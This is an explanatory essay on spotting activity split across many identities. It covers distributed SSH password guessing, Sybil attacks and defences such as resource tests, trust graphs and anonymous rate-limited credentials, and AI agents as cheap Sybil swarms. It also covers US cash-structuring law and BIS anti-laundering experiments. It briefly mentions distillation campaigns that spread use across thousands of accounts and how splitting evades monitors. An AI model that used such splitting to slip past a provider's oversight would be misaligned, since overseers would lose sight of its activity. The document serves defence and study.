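In one example from computer security, defenders began with the total and only then looked for the identities. Attackers often try to break into servers by guessing passwords for SSH, a service for logging in to a computer remotely. The usual defence blocks an internet address after too many failures. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. The attempts were obviously connected, because the usernames ran in alphabetical order from "aaa", but a program that counts failures per address would miss an address that appears only once or twice.

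Javed and Paxson, in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), looked for such attacks in eight years of records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had 2,243 SSH servers and 4,364 users. They first removed the easy cases, addresses with at least 20 failed logins and no successful ones on a single server within an hour. Then they counted the failures in each batch of 100 login attempts across the whole laboratory. The fixed batch size makes the counts comparable, whereas with hourly failure rates, two failures in four attempts during a quiet hour would look as bad as 25 in 50.

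A normal batch had seven failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.24. Javed and Paxson wanted to detect an increase of ten failures per batch. Their method keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each batch, it adds the number of failures minus 12 to the total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm once it passes 20. A normal batch subtracts five on average, so the total stays near zero. With ten extra failures per batch, the total instead rises by five on average and triggers an alarm after about five batches, or one day's logins. Javed and Paxson calculated that an attacker could make only about 45 guesses a day without detection, however many addresses the guesses came from.

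The laboratory was small and its users seldom failed to log in, so adding up all users' failures works here, although it was hopeless in the archive. Five batches together have a standard deviation of about 9.5 failures, so 50 extra failures in a day would be more than 5 standard deviations above the mean.

The standard deviation in the laboratory's data was 4.24. It would have been about 2.6 if every login had failed independently with the same probability. The actual figure is higher because a person who has forgotten a password fails repeatedly, and some people mistype more than others. The difference amounts to a correlation of only about 0.02 between logins in a batch, but ignoring it would give ten extra failures a score of 3.9 instead of the correct 2.4.

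Javed and Paxson allowed for this extra variation, but false alarms were still more common than their model predicts. The model predicts one false alarm in every 3,720 batches, or about four in eight years at five batches a day. They give 16 rather than four, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The detector raised 12 false alarms on data from which they had removed likely attackers. Failures may have clustered in time, which a model that treats each batch separately does not account for.

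An alarm shows that something has changed but not who is responsible. Javed and Paxson first checked whether the alarm would still have gone off without the address that had failed most often. About three-quarters of the time it would not have, so they set those cases aside as the work of a single address. In the remaining cases, they excluded addresses that had previously logged in under the same username or one that differed by a single character. They then looked, partly by hand, for what they called "coordination glue", which meant many addresses trying the same servers or the same usernames.

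The detector found 99 periods of apparent attack, but nine were false alarms. Of the 90 real ones, 62 involved a common set of servers and 25 involved the username "root". Javed and Paxson could find no common feature in the other three. They grouped the 90 into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 addresses, and found that they had wrongly classed 37 harmless addresses as attackers. Attackers broke in during two of the campaigns, one of which the laboratory had apparently never noticed.

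Those are good results, but Javed and Paxson could not measure the detector's recall because nobody had an independent record of most of the attacks. The figure of 37 also depends partly on how they defined hostile addresses. They treated any address in an attack as hostile if it never logged in successfully, so a visitor who gave up after forgetting a password would count as a correct detection.

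A monitor that counted failures separately on each server would have missed every campaign, but many could have been caught without linking addresses to each other. Javed and Paxson name only three that would also have escaped a monitor that added up each address's attempts across the whole laboratory. Such a monitor could have caught the July 2012 campaign, in which two addresses each averaged more than 20,000 attempts an hour but made only about one attempt per machine.

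## Sybil attacks and ways to limit the number of identities

In the archive example, a person with N identities can read about 60N extra records a day before the average identity's score reaches the alarm threshold. A better monitor lowers the figure of 60 records per identity. A system can also try to keep N small by making it hard for one person to hold many identities.

Research on this problem grew out of peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. A network might keep three copies of a file on three computers in case one fails. The copies give no protection if the three computers are really one machine using three names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term and argued that a large network cannot prevent such attacks without a trusted authority, except under unrealistic conditions.

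### What strangers can prove to one another

Douceur distinguishes *entities*, such as the computers in a network, from *identities*, the names they use with one another. An honest entity presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present several. In the model, entities have no direct connections and communicate only by broadcasting messages, which always arrive. Real networks are less reliable, so if entities cannot tell whether identities belong to different entities in the model, they cannot do so in a real network either.

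An entity can generate a pair of cryptographic keys, one secret and one public, and use a short code computed from the public key as its identity. Nobody without the secret key can impersonate it, and it can prove later that it is still the same identity. But this doesn't limit the number of identities, because the entity can generate a thousand pairs.

Without an authority to ask, a computer can only test identities itself or rely on other identities to vouch for them. The only direct evidence that two identities belong to different entities is their completing a task that one entity could not complete alone. Douceur suggests testing communication, storage or computing power. To test communication, a computer could accept only identities that answer within a short time. To test storage, it could give each identity a large amount of unique data and later ask for excerpts. To test computing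 power, it could choose a random number y and ask each identity to find x and z such that joining x, y and z and applying a scrambling function called a hash gives a result ending in n binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the time needed to find a solution, but checking one always takes a single calculation.

Any such test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an entity with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it under ρ identities. If a cheap phone can solve the puzzle in a minute, someone with a thousand times its computing power can have a thousand identities.

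Even this limit depends on testing all identities at the same moment. Otherwise the entity can solve a puzzle for one identity, then use the same processor for the next, and repeat this for any number of identities. Most systems admit newcomers whenever they arrive, so they have this weakness. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a computer can keep requesting new excerpts of the stored data and reject an identity that has deleted it. But the data would permanently take up most of each participant's storage, which wastes the space unless the data was worth storing anyway.

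Vouching spreads the work of testing but adds weaknesses. Suppose a computer accepts any identity that ten accepted identities vouch for. An entity with eleven times the minimum resources can get ten identities accepted, then use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an entity with only the minimum resources can get many identities accepted if honest participants test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 such participants, it can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 1,000 identities accepted.

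For tests and vouching to work, all participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all identities simultaneously, and each identity must need more vouchers than there are dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur thought no large network could meet these conditions. He also warned that designers may make a system depend on an authority without giving that dependence much thought. For example, a network that derives identities from internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate them, and a change in how they allocate addresses can weaken the network. Blocking password guessers by address also depends on these organisations.

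An AI company that issues accounts is an authority, so Douceur's argument does not rule out a solution. But the company still needs evidence that connects an account to a person. Three laboratories used roughly 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns, even though Anthropic had issued all of them. Douceur's argument applies more directly to agents that meet on the open internet. Reid and colleagues distinguish these "open environments", which have no central governing authority, from systems that one organisation governs and from shared platforms whose members agree on rules.

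### Making identities expensive

The archive could charge for each identity. At $10 each, hiding 1,000 extra reads would cost $170 (17 identities) if the archive tests each identity separately, and $2,780 (278 identities) if it pools their reads. An honest reader pays $10 either way. Charging for identities and linking them are therefore more useful together than apart, although even $2,780 will not deter someone who values the records at more than that.

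Identities that are easy to create also let people escape a bad reputation. A user can behave badly, discard the identity and return under a new one, which Feldman and Chuang (2005) call "whitewashing" in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*. Other users then have good reason to distrust every newcomer, including the honest ones.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the losses that this distrust causes. In their model, a large population of players forms random pairs in each period. If both players in a pair cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheat gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up each identity's past actions. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives.

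If players cannot change identities, they can all agree to cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous period, and this threat is enough to keep everyone cooperating. If new identities are free, a player can cheat and return as a newcomer. One solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are sometimes allowed to cheat them in return. Established players then behave well because they would lose more by starting again than they would gain by cheating. Honest newcomers also bear this loss, and the average gain per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each period. The average gain is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each period and about 0.89 if a fifth leave.

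Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no stable set of rules does substantially better than dues, as long as α is below 0.3. For example, players could distrust newcomers only after a period in which someone has cheated. In a large population this helps honest newcomers very little, because someone cheats or makes a mistake in almost every period.

An entry fee can replace the dues, and it wastes nothing if the players are alike, because the money can go back to them. It works badly if some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the players leave each period and money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. A wealthy player who cheats gains an extra 1 and then has to buy a new identity, so the fee deters cheating only if it feels like a loss of at least 1. To a poor player, the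 same fee feels like a loss of at least 100, although the whole game is worth only about 10 to them. An AI company would have the same difficulty setting a fee that deters a state-sponsored espionage group without excluding students.

Dues and fees are also a weaker defence against fragmentation than against whitewashing. A whitewasher pays again after every offence, but someone who splits an activity pays once for each identity and can keep using all of them until a monitor notices. Relying on a long record of good behaviour is not a sufficient defence either. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) points out that fake identities can behave well at first and attack later, and that the damage can be much larger than anything they contributed.

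### Using friendships to find fake accounts

On a social network, an attacker can create a thousand accounts and connect them to one another, but can connect to a real user only if that user agrees. The fake accounts may therefore form a large region with relatively few links to real users. Researchers call these links *attack edges*. Their number depends on how many real users the attacker has persuaded to connect, not on how many fake accounts there are.

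Several defences look for this bottleneck using a *random walk*, which repeatedly follows a randomly chosen connection from one account to another. In a well-connected, or *fast-mixing*, network, a fairly short walk is about equally likely to end on any connection, wherever it started. A walk that starts at a real user's account will probably stay among real users for a while because few connections lead to fake accounts.

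SybilGuard lets each member of a peer-to-peer network use walks through the network to decide whom to accept. Each member fixes a random rule for forwarding messages, so that messages from a given friend always go to the same next friend. These rules define routes through the network. One member accepts another if their routes cross and the other has registered its identity at the crossing. In a network of n honest members, two routes that each visit somewhat more than √n effectively random members will probably cross, as in the birthday paradox.

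Routes from fake identities can reach honest members only over an attack edge. Because the forwarding rules are fixed, all routes that cross the same attack edge follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. The number of distinct routes from each attack edge is therefore smaller than the number of steps in a route, and each route can register only one identity. This limits how many fake identities honest members will accept per attack edge, even if the attacker has created millions.

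SybilGuard's cap is fairly loose. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reports that in a simulated network of a million honest members, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge. About 500 attack edges were enough for the fakes to outnumber the honest members. With more than about 15,000, SybilGuard no longer capped the number of fakes.

SybilLimit replaces each long route with many short ones and compares where they end. Short routes are less likely to reach the fakes. If there are g attack edges and n honest members, a route of l steps from a random honest member has at most a gl/n chance of crossing an attack edge. With a million honest members and 100 attack edges, that limit is 0.2% for 20 steps and 20% for 2,000. SybilLimit accepted only about ten fakes per attack edge in the simulation, so the attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges for the fakes to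 outnumber the honest members. Yu and colleagues also proved that no defence based on fast mixing can reduce the number of fakes per attack edge to zero.

A company that runs a social network can use a simpler method because it can see all the connections. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes SybilRank, which starts by giving "trust" to a few accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its connections. With enough rounds, the trust would spread over the whole network, including the fakes, so SybilRank stops early, after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts, n. It then divides each account's trust by its number of connections, since popular accounts collect more, and ranks the accounts by the result. If the attack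 edges are randomly placed and the real users' part of the network is fast mixing, the number of fakes that rank above real users is at most proportional to log n per attack edge.

SybilRank did well at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users. Tuenti had 14 full-time employees checking accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, about 90% were fake, as were nearly all of the lowest 50,000. By checking these 200,000 accounts instead of the reported ones, the employees could find 18 times as many fakes in the same time. These figures do not measure how many fakes SybilRank missed. Cao and colleagues did not propose suspending accounts automatically, because no point in the ranking cleanly separated fakes from real users.

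Two years before SybilRank, *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods and found that all four work by detecting the close-knit community around a trusted account. They therefore work well when honest users form one community, but if honest users form several communities with few links between them, members of a distant community look much like fakes.

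Viswanath and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated network of 512 honest accounts. They gradually rearranged the links until the accounts formed two communities of 256, with only five links between them. They kept the same number of honest accounts, the same number of links among them, and the same 40 links to a group of 256 fake accounts. As the two communities became more separate, all four methods became less accurate, until they were little better than guessing. Across eight real networks, accuracy also fell as community structure increased, with a correlation of −0.81. An attacker who knew the network's structure could do further damage by choosing connections carefully.

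SybilRank deals with part of this objection by placing trusted accounts in every large community, which at Tuenti meant checking only about 100 accounts. But it still depends on fake accounts having few real users as friends. Boshmaf (2016) later tested a rival method, Íntegro, at Tuenti. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept requests from fakes and gives their connections less weight. In some comparisons, its *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that were fake, was about ten times that of SybilRank. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been around 10% or less in those comparisons, far below the 90% that Cao and colleagues had reported on the same network.

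A new account has few connections for any of these methods to use. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a system tested on Facebook that also considers whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Among accounts that had sent only a few requests, it ranked a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one more than nine times in ten. But it relies on people to recognise and refuse suspicious requests, and an account that only sends prompts to a language model makes no friend requests.

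### Checking who someone is

A company can instead ask for a passport or another official document and allow each person one account, or a known number of accounts. This stops the simplest Sybil attack, in which one person opens many accounts under invented names, because each further identity requires another real person's documents. Verification makes extra identities scarcer, but it does not guarantee that the verified person is the one using the account, since some people rent out their verified accounts and others have theirs stolen.

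Verification also excludes people without suitable documents and puts others at risk. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, whose members may fear that employers or relatives will find out. Yu and colleagues doubt that users worldwide would all trust a single organisation to run the checks, especially if it collected sensitive information.

Verifying a person's identity does not show that they are acting alone. Fifty employees of one company can each pass an identity check honestly and then work on the same campaign. Linking their accounts requires information about their common employer or their activity, which a passport does not contain.

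### Limiting use without tracking the user

A system can limit each person to one identity without knowing which identity is theirs. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an intermediary give each person a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each *arena*, such as a group of related forums. People could still use ordinary pseudonyms, but others would distrust those pseudonyms, so anyone with good intentions would want the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A person who behaved badly could not discard it and start again.

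The intermediary must check who is asking but should not learn which identifier they receive. Friedman and Resnick explain the solution with an envelope. A woman writes her new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not asked before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. She can then take out the letter and prove that the intermediary approved her identifier, although the intermediary has never seen it.

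A *blind signature* does this with arithmetic. In the widely used RSA system, anyone can check a signature with a public number e, but only the signer knows the matching secret number d. The signer signs a message m by raising it to the power d. All calculations use remainders after division by a large public number. The woman picks a random r and sends the intermediary m × rᵉ, which hides m. The intermediary raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ × r, because raising to the power d undoes raising to the power e. She divides by r and gets mᵈ, a valid signature on a message the intermediary never saw.

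The intermediary might still guess who owns a new identifier if it appears just after somebody asks for one. Users can avoid this by waiting a random time before first using their identifier.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to an internet where AI systems can pass for people. An issuer such as a government would give each person at most one credential, which would prove to a website that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. The holder would have a different pseudonym on each website, so that websites could not combine their records. However, if websites accept credentials from several issuers, a person could hold one from each, so the limit on credentials per person would be the number of issuers.

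Other credentials limit how often someone can do something. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes one. Suppose a service allows k uses a day. The issuer checks that a person has no credential yet, then signs a secret number s without seeing it. For use number j on day t, the person's software computes a tag F(s, t, j), where F is a function whose results look random to anyone who does not know s. The software sends the tag with a *zero-knowledge proof* that the issuer signed s, that j is between 1 and k, and that the tag is correct. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

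The service checks the proof and checks whether it has already received the tag that day. Each person has only k valid tags a day, so any use after the first k has to repeat a tag, and the service refuses it. But the service cannot tell whether two different tags came from the same person.

The scheme can also identify people who break the limit. Each use includes a second number that works like a point on a straight line whose position encodes the person's identity. One point does not reveal the line, but using the same tag again gives a second point, which is enough to work out the line and so the person's identity.

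Cloudflare proposed using credentials of this kind for AI agents in *Anonymous credentials* (2025). One version allows a fixed number of uses, as described above. Another holds a balance of credits, and after each request the service returns a new token for the remaining balance. The credit version suits agents better because one request may use far more of a service's resources than another.

These credentials limit the total but make monitoring harder. If the archive lets each person read 100 records a day with unlinkable tags, nobody with a single credential can read more. But the archive cannot add up a person's reads over a week or notice that all 100 records concern the same family, because by design each read appears to come from a new identity with no history. A permanent pseudonym for each service, as in Friedman and Resnick's proposal, is less private but lets the service link all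 of a person's activity there. It does not help with a campaign spread over several services.

### When the participants are agents

Methods for limiting identities mostly assume that each participant is a person or a computer that someone had to buy. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that an attacker can copy a model "at negligible cost" and run "Sybil swarms" of the copies. They point out that there may be thousands of structurally identical agents with nothing to tell them apart. An agent also has no body or birth certificate to check.

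Douceur's resource tests are even weaker against AI agents. Agents run on rented computers, so an attacker can rent extra computing power for the few minutes a test lasts. Defenses based on social graphs are weaker too, because a link between two agents may take no effort to create and need not represent a person's trust.

Registering an identity can cost money. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that creating one type of programmable account on the Ethereum blockchain costs roughly 18 times as much in fees as an ordinary transfer. But an older type of account needs only a cryptographic key, which software can generate for free. The paper also reports that only two of 13 Ethereum standards specific to AI agents had been finalized.

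Dues work poorly for agents because many agents exist only for a single task. A month's probation would be pointless for a subagent that runs for ten minutes, and Friedman and Resnick's result does not cover populations that change so quickly. If the dues apply to the principal, new subagents can start work at once, but then the system must be able to identify each subagent's principal.

A person may also have good reasons to run many agents. Moltbook had about 88 agents per owner, and a developer's coding agent may start several subagents to fix one bug. A limit of one agent per person would stop ordinary work. A limit of one credential per person would allow that work, but it would not reveal how many agents were using the credential, so proof that a person is unique does not prove that they run only one agent.

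*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which a verified person registers agents and remains responsible for what they do. Each agent's identifier is a cryptographic commitment to its program, and the agent has to prove that it is running that program, which prevents anyone from secretly substituting a different one. However, the system does not count copies. If the person runs the same program with the same settings on fifty machines, all fifty can give the same proof.

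Ramil and colleagues combine a fingerprint of the model with a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic identifier and a link to the responsible person. The fingerprint and the behaviour record are not a reliable way to count agents, because identical copies have identical models and tend to behave alike. Each agent's identifier must be unique, but one person can still generate a thousand identifiers. The link to the person is more useful for limiting the number of participants because it lets a service count people instead of agents. Delegation tokens can extend this link to subagents.

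A service can then limit the total activity of a person's agents instead of trying to count them. Credentials that allow k uses a day are well suited to this. A principal who divides 100 uses among 50 agents still has only 100 uses, and the service does not need to know how many agents there are. The agents do have to coordinate, because two that accidentally use the same number j will produce the same tag, and the service may mistake this for cheating. An orchestrator can avoid the problem by giving each subagent its own range of numbers. Choosing k is harder. A limit that suits a private individual would stop a large company's agents within minutes, but a service that sets a higher limit for companies needs to check that they are real companies.

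Some designs still treat each agent as a separate participant. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes rules for agents that jointly maintain a collection of knowledge and vote on what to include. New agents have the lowest voting weight, cannot review others' work and begin in a restricted area. These restrictions are dues in Friedman and Resnick's sense. But the lowest weight is above zero, so enough new agents can outvote an established one. For example, if a newcomer's vote counted for a tenth of an established agent's, eleven newcomers could outvote that agent.

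Johnson also notes that a ban has few social consequences for an agent, and that many agents keep no memory between interactions. An agent may not know it has been punished, so the system cannot rely on the threat of punishment to change its behaviour and has to enforce restrictions itself by refusing access. Johnson's agents are identified by access keys, and a ban on one key does not affect an operator's other keys. Johnson tested the rules in a simulation with 100 agents, where they performed better than a simple majority vote, but left a full analysis of Sybil attacks to later work.

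Even a perfect limit of one agent per person would not make the votes independent. As Johnson points out, agents that use the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred people with one agent each could therefore produce a hundred votes that are little better than one, even if every identity is genuine and nobody coordinated.

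## How banks add up split transactions

Banks have to identify their customers, so they can add up what one person does under several account numbers, which the strangers in Douceur's networks could not do. Since 1970, US law has required banks to report large cash transactions to the government, and some people split their cash into smaller amounts to avoid the reports. Congress and the Treasury responded by requiring banks to add up the smaller amounts, making such splitting a crime, and requiring banks to report suspicious transactions.

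### Three deposits at two branches

A US bank must send the Treasury a *currency transaction report* when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, the report must state what the bank checked to identify the customer, such as a driver's licence number, and the bank may not just write "known customer".

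Under that rule alone, avoiding a report would be as easy as staying under the hospital's limit of 100 records. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

Suppose a café owner deposits $4,000 at one branch in the morning, another $4,000 there at lunchtime and $4,000 at a second branch in the afternoon. Neither branch has taken more than $8,000, but all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so the total is $12,000 and the bank must report it. The same would apply if three employees had made the deposits for the owner, or if the money had gone into three of the owner's accounts.

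If the third deposit came a day later, the daily totals would be $8,000 and $4,000, and neither would require a report. Weekend deposits count toward the next business day, however, so deposits of $4,000 on Saturday, Sunday and Monday would total $12,000 for Monday and require a report. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, so $6,000 in and $6,000 out would not require one. Each total covers one person's cash in one direction on one business day at one bank.

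The rule applies only if the bank knows that the transactions belong together. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, considered a case in which two agents of the same licensed company each handled one transaction without knowing about the other's. The company knew about both, so it had to file a report. Under the equivalent rule for casinos, *§ 1021.313* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a casino counts as knowing about the transactions if any employee learns of them at work, including from the casino's own records. The rule for banks has no such definition. Requiring knowledge protects a bank from blame for links it could not have found, but it also gives the bank little reason to look for links.

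Even a bank that knows its customers well may be unsure whether to count several of them as one person. One bank asked FinCEN about a Mr Smith, who was the main owner of three separately incorporated businesses and paid the employees of all three from a single account. FinCEN replied that the answer depended on all the facts, and that common ownership alone was not enough to count the businesses as one person. After banks asked about other arrangements, FinCEN issued broader guidance. The shared payroll account suggests that Mr Smith ran his companies as one business, much as shared payment methods suggested to Anthropic that DeepSeek's accounts had a single operator.

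### Splitting as an offence

The aggregation rule doesn't cover deposits made on different days or at different banks. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, Congress was responding to schemes that laundered drug money by splitting cash transactions, a practice several federal appeals courts had not considered a crime.

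The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, so splitting cash for an unrelated reason is legal. FinCEN's regulations define structuring to include cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by one person or several acting together.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows what the offence added. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno. A week later he brought $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. A casino employee then took him to nearby banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought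 several cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. Each bank handled only one transaction, which was too small to report, and had no others to add to it.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the cash was illegal. Proving that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them was not enough.

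The government had argued that no ordinary person would structure transactions innocently. The majority disagreed and gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of more than $10,000 once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might make small deposits because they fear that the bank's reports will attract burglars, or to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

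Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Convicted defendants also filed a large number of petitions with the courts. Congress removed "willfully" from the offence in September of the same year. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report, so the shopkeeper in the Court's example would be guilty even if she had never heard of structuring.

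The bank cannot settle such a case from its records alone. Another shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week because that is what her shop takes in. Her records would be identical to the first shopkeeper's, though only the first would be breaking the law.

### Reports that depend on judgement

A bank can use a *suspicious activity report* to pass on its doubts without proving anyone's purpose. Among other cases, it must file one when transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone designed them to avoid a report. The café owner's deposits could therefore lead to a report even if she spread them over several days and stayed below $10,000 each day.

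In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the federal bank regulators said that transactions at or near the $10,000 threshold are not by themselves sufficient reason to file a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some further reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the $10,000 reporting requirement. The regulators also said that banks need not record why they decided not to file, or carry out a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to treat the suggestion as a requirement.

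These answers clarified the existing rules without changing them, and the $10,000 threshold was still in force in August 2026. It dates from 1970, when $10,000 bought about as much as $80,000 does today, so it now applies to much smaller transactions, in real terms, than Congress had in mind. Anthony, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a letter to regulators that the thresholds should rise with inflation. In July, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that members of Congress also wanted a higher threshold. FinCEN's director replied that the Treasury might raise it, although the bureau's current proposal did not include the change.

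FinCEN published that proposal in April 2026. It would let banks concentrate on the customers and activities that pose the greatest risk. In late October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported that people were still debating whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or merely weaker. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed changes to the rules on how banks find out about their customers. The FDIC (2026), a bank regulator, welcomed the changes for giving banks more flexibility.

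The Treasury is also considering whether the thresholds should depend on how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This would resemble the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, because new customers would face closer scrutiny until they had built up a record. It would also make an old account more valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

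In some places the Treasury has lowered the threshold instead. PolicyRisk describes an order, in effect from 7 March to 2 September 2026, that required money services businesses, such as currency exchanges, in listed areas near the southwest border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Cutting the threshold tenfold means someone avoiding reports needs about ten times as many transactions, but it also produces reports on many people who are sending home part of their wages.

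### Linked transactions outside the United States

Other rules are less specific about what links transactions. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommends that banks identify one-off customers whose transactions reach $15,000 or €15,000, in one operation or several that appear to be linked. The European Union's 2015 directive uses the same wording. An EU regulation that will apply from July 2027 lowers the general threshold to €10,000. It also prohibits businesses from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services, counting linked payments together.

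These rules have no one-day limit, and payments only need to appear linked. The rules can therefore cover a series of payments that the US rule for banks would treat separately, but two banks may disagree about what looks linked. The United States uses a similar idea for other businesses, such as car dealers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), these businesses must report cash above $10,000 whether it arrives in one transaction or in "2 or more related transactions".

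### What a single bank misses

None of these rules lets a bank add up transactions it has never seen. The effect of this gap is hard to measure because nobody has a complete record of real money laundering. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, therefore ran two experiments on artificial payment data.

BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) used data representing two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, which used 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers added two kinds of money laundering to the data. In one, launderers split a sum across layers of accounts and then recombine it, and the account holders take a small cut at each step. In the other, called *smurfing*, launderers deposit cash in amounts below the reporting threshold and move it on through other accounts. Each scheme lasted at most 14 days.

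The researchers compared three views of the same payments: that of each institution alone, that of a monitor covering one country, and that of a monitor covering all six countries. For each view, they tested four machine learning models and a set of fixed rules of the kind banks commonly use. One of the models, a *graph neural network*, is designed to learn from the connections between accounts as well as from the accounts themselves.

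Fixed rules at a single institution caught at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning models limited to one institution's data caught more than twice as many, and the graph neural network caught about 80% using payments from all six countries. About half of the improvement therefore came from better models, without any data sharing.

Most of the models trained on labelled examples also produced fewer false positives than fixed rules at a single institution. The reduction was about 40% with one institution's data and about 75% with a whole country's. These models improved slightly more with cross-border data.

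Two simpler models improved only slightly when they received more data. According to BIS, this was mainly because nobody had adapted them to each view. The graph neural network also had a natural advantage, because payments show which accounts have dealt with one another. Like the archive's list of employers, this information greatly reduces the number of groups a monitor has to consider.

BIS then tested whether institutions could get these benefits without showing one another their customers' payments. It first tried *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but the encrypted payments were too large for the computers to handle. The researchers instead encrypted only the personal details and added random noise to the rest. With this protection, a central system covering all six countries still caught about 75% of the launderers, and separate national systems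 caught about 60%.

In another arrangement, called *federated learning*, institutions kept their payment records private and shared only what their models had learned. It caught slightly under 70% of the launderers but reduced false positives by only 40%, about as much as a good model at a single institution could. It also tended to miss the connections between launderers at different institutions. What a model learns from other banks can help it recognize a suspicious account, but it doesn't identify which account at another bank received the money.

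### A smaller gain in a fairer test

BIS's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England published in June 2025, measured the value of a wider view more directly. It used a year of artificial data modelled on the United Kingdom, with 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks and 308 million transactions. About 1% of the accounts were involved in one of 2,000 laundering schemes, which followed ten patterns.

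Each bank had full data on its own customers, including their cash transactions. The payment system connecting the banks had data on transfers between all of them, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded account numbers. The banks and the payment system used the same type of machine learning model, and each flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as most suspicious. In a third arrangement, the banks received the payment system's scores and learned from past cases when to rely on them.

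| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known patterns | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The payment system could see all eight banks at once, but in less detail than each bank saw its own accounts, and it found slightly fewer illicit accounts than the banks did. Together they found 49%, compared with 44% for the banks alone, which BIS reports as a 12% improvement because it measures the increase relative to the 44%. Since about 1% of accounts were illicit and each method flagged 1%, these figures also give the approximate share of flags that were correct. Of every 1,000 flagged accounts, about 560 were innocent when the banks worked alone and about 510 when they worked with the payment system.

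Help from the payment system improved detection most for schemes that used many accounts at different banks, doubling accuracy for some of them. It helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. The banks also gained much less if they simply combined the two scores instead of learning when the payment system's score was likely to be right.

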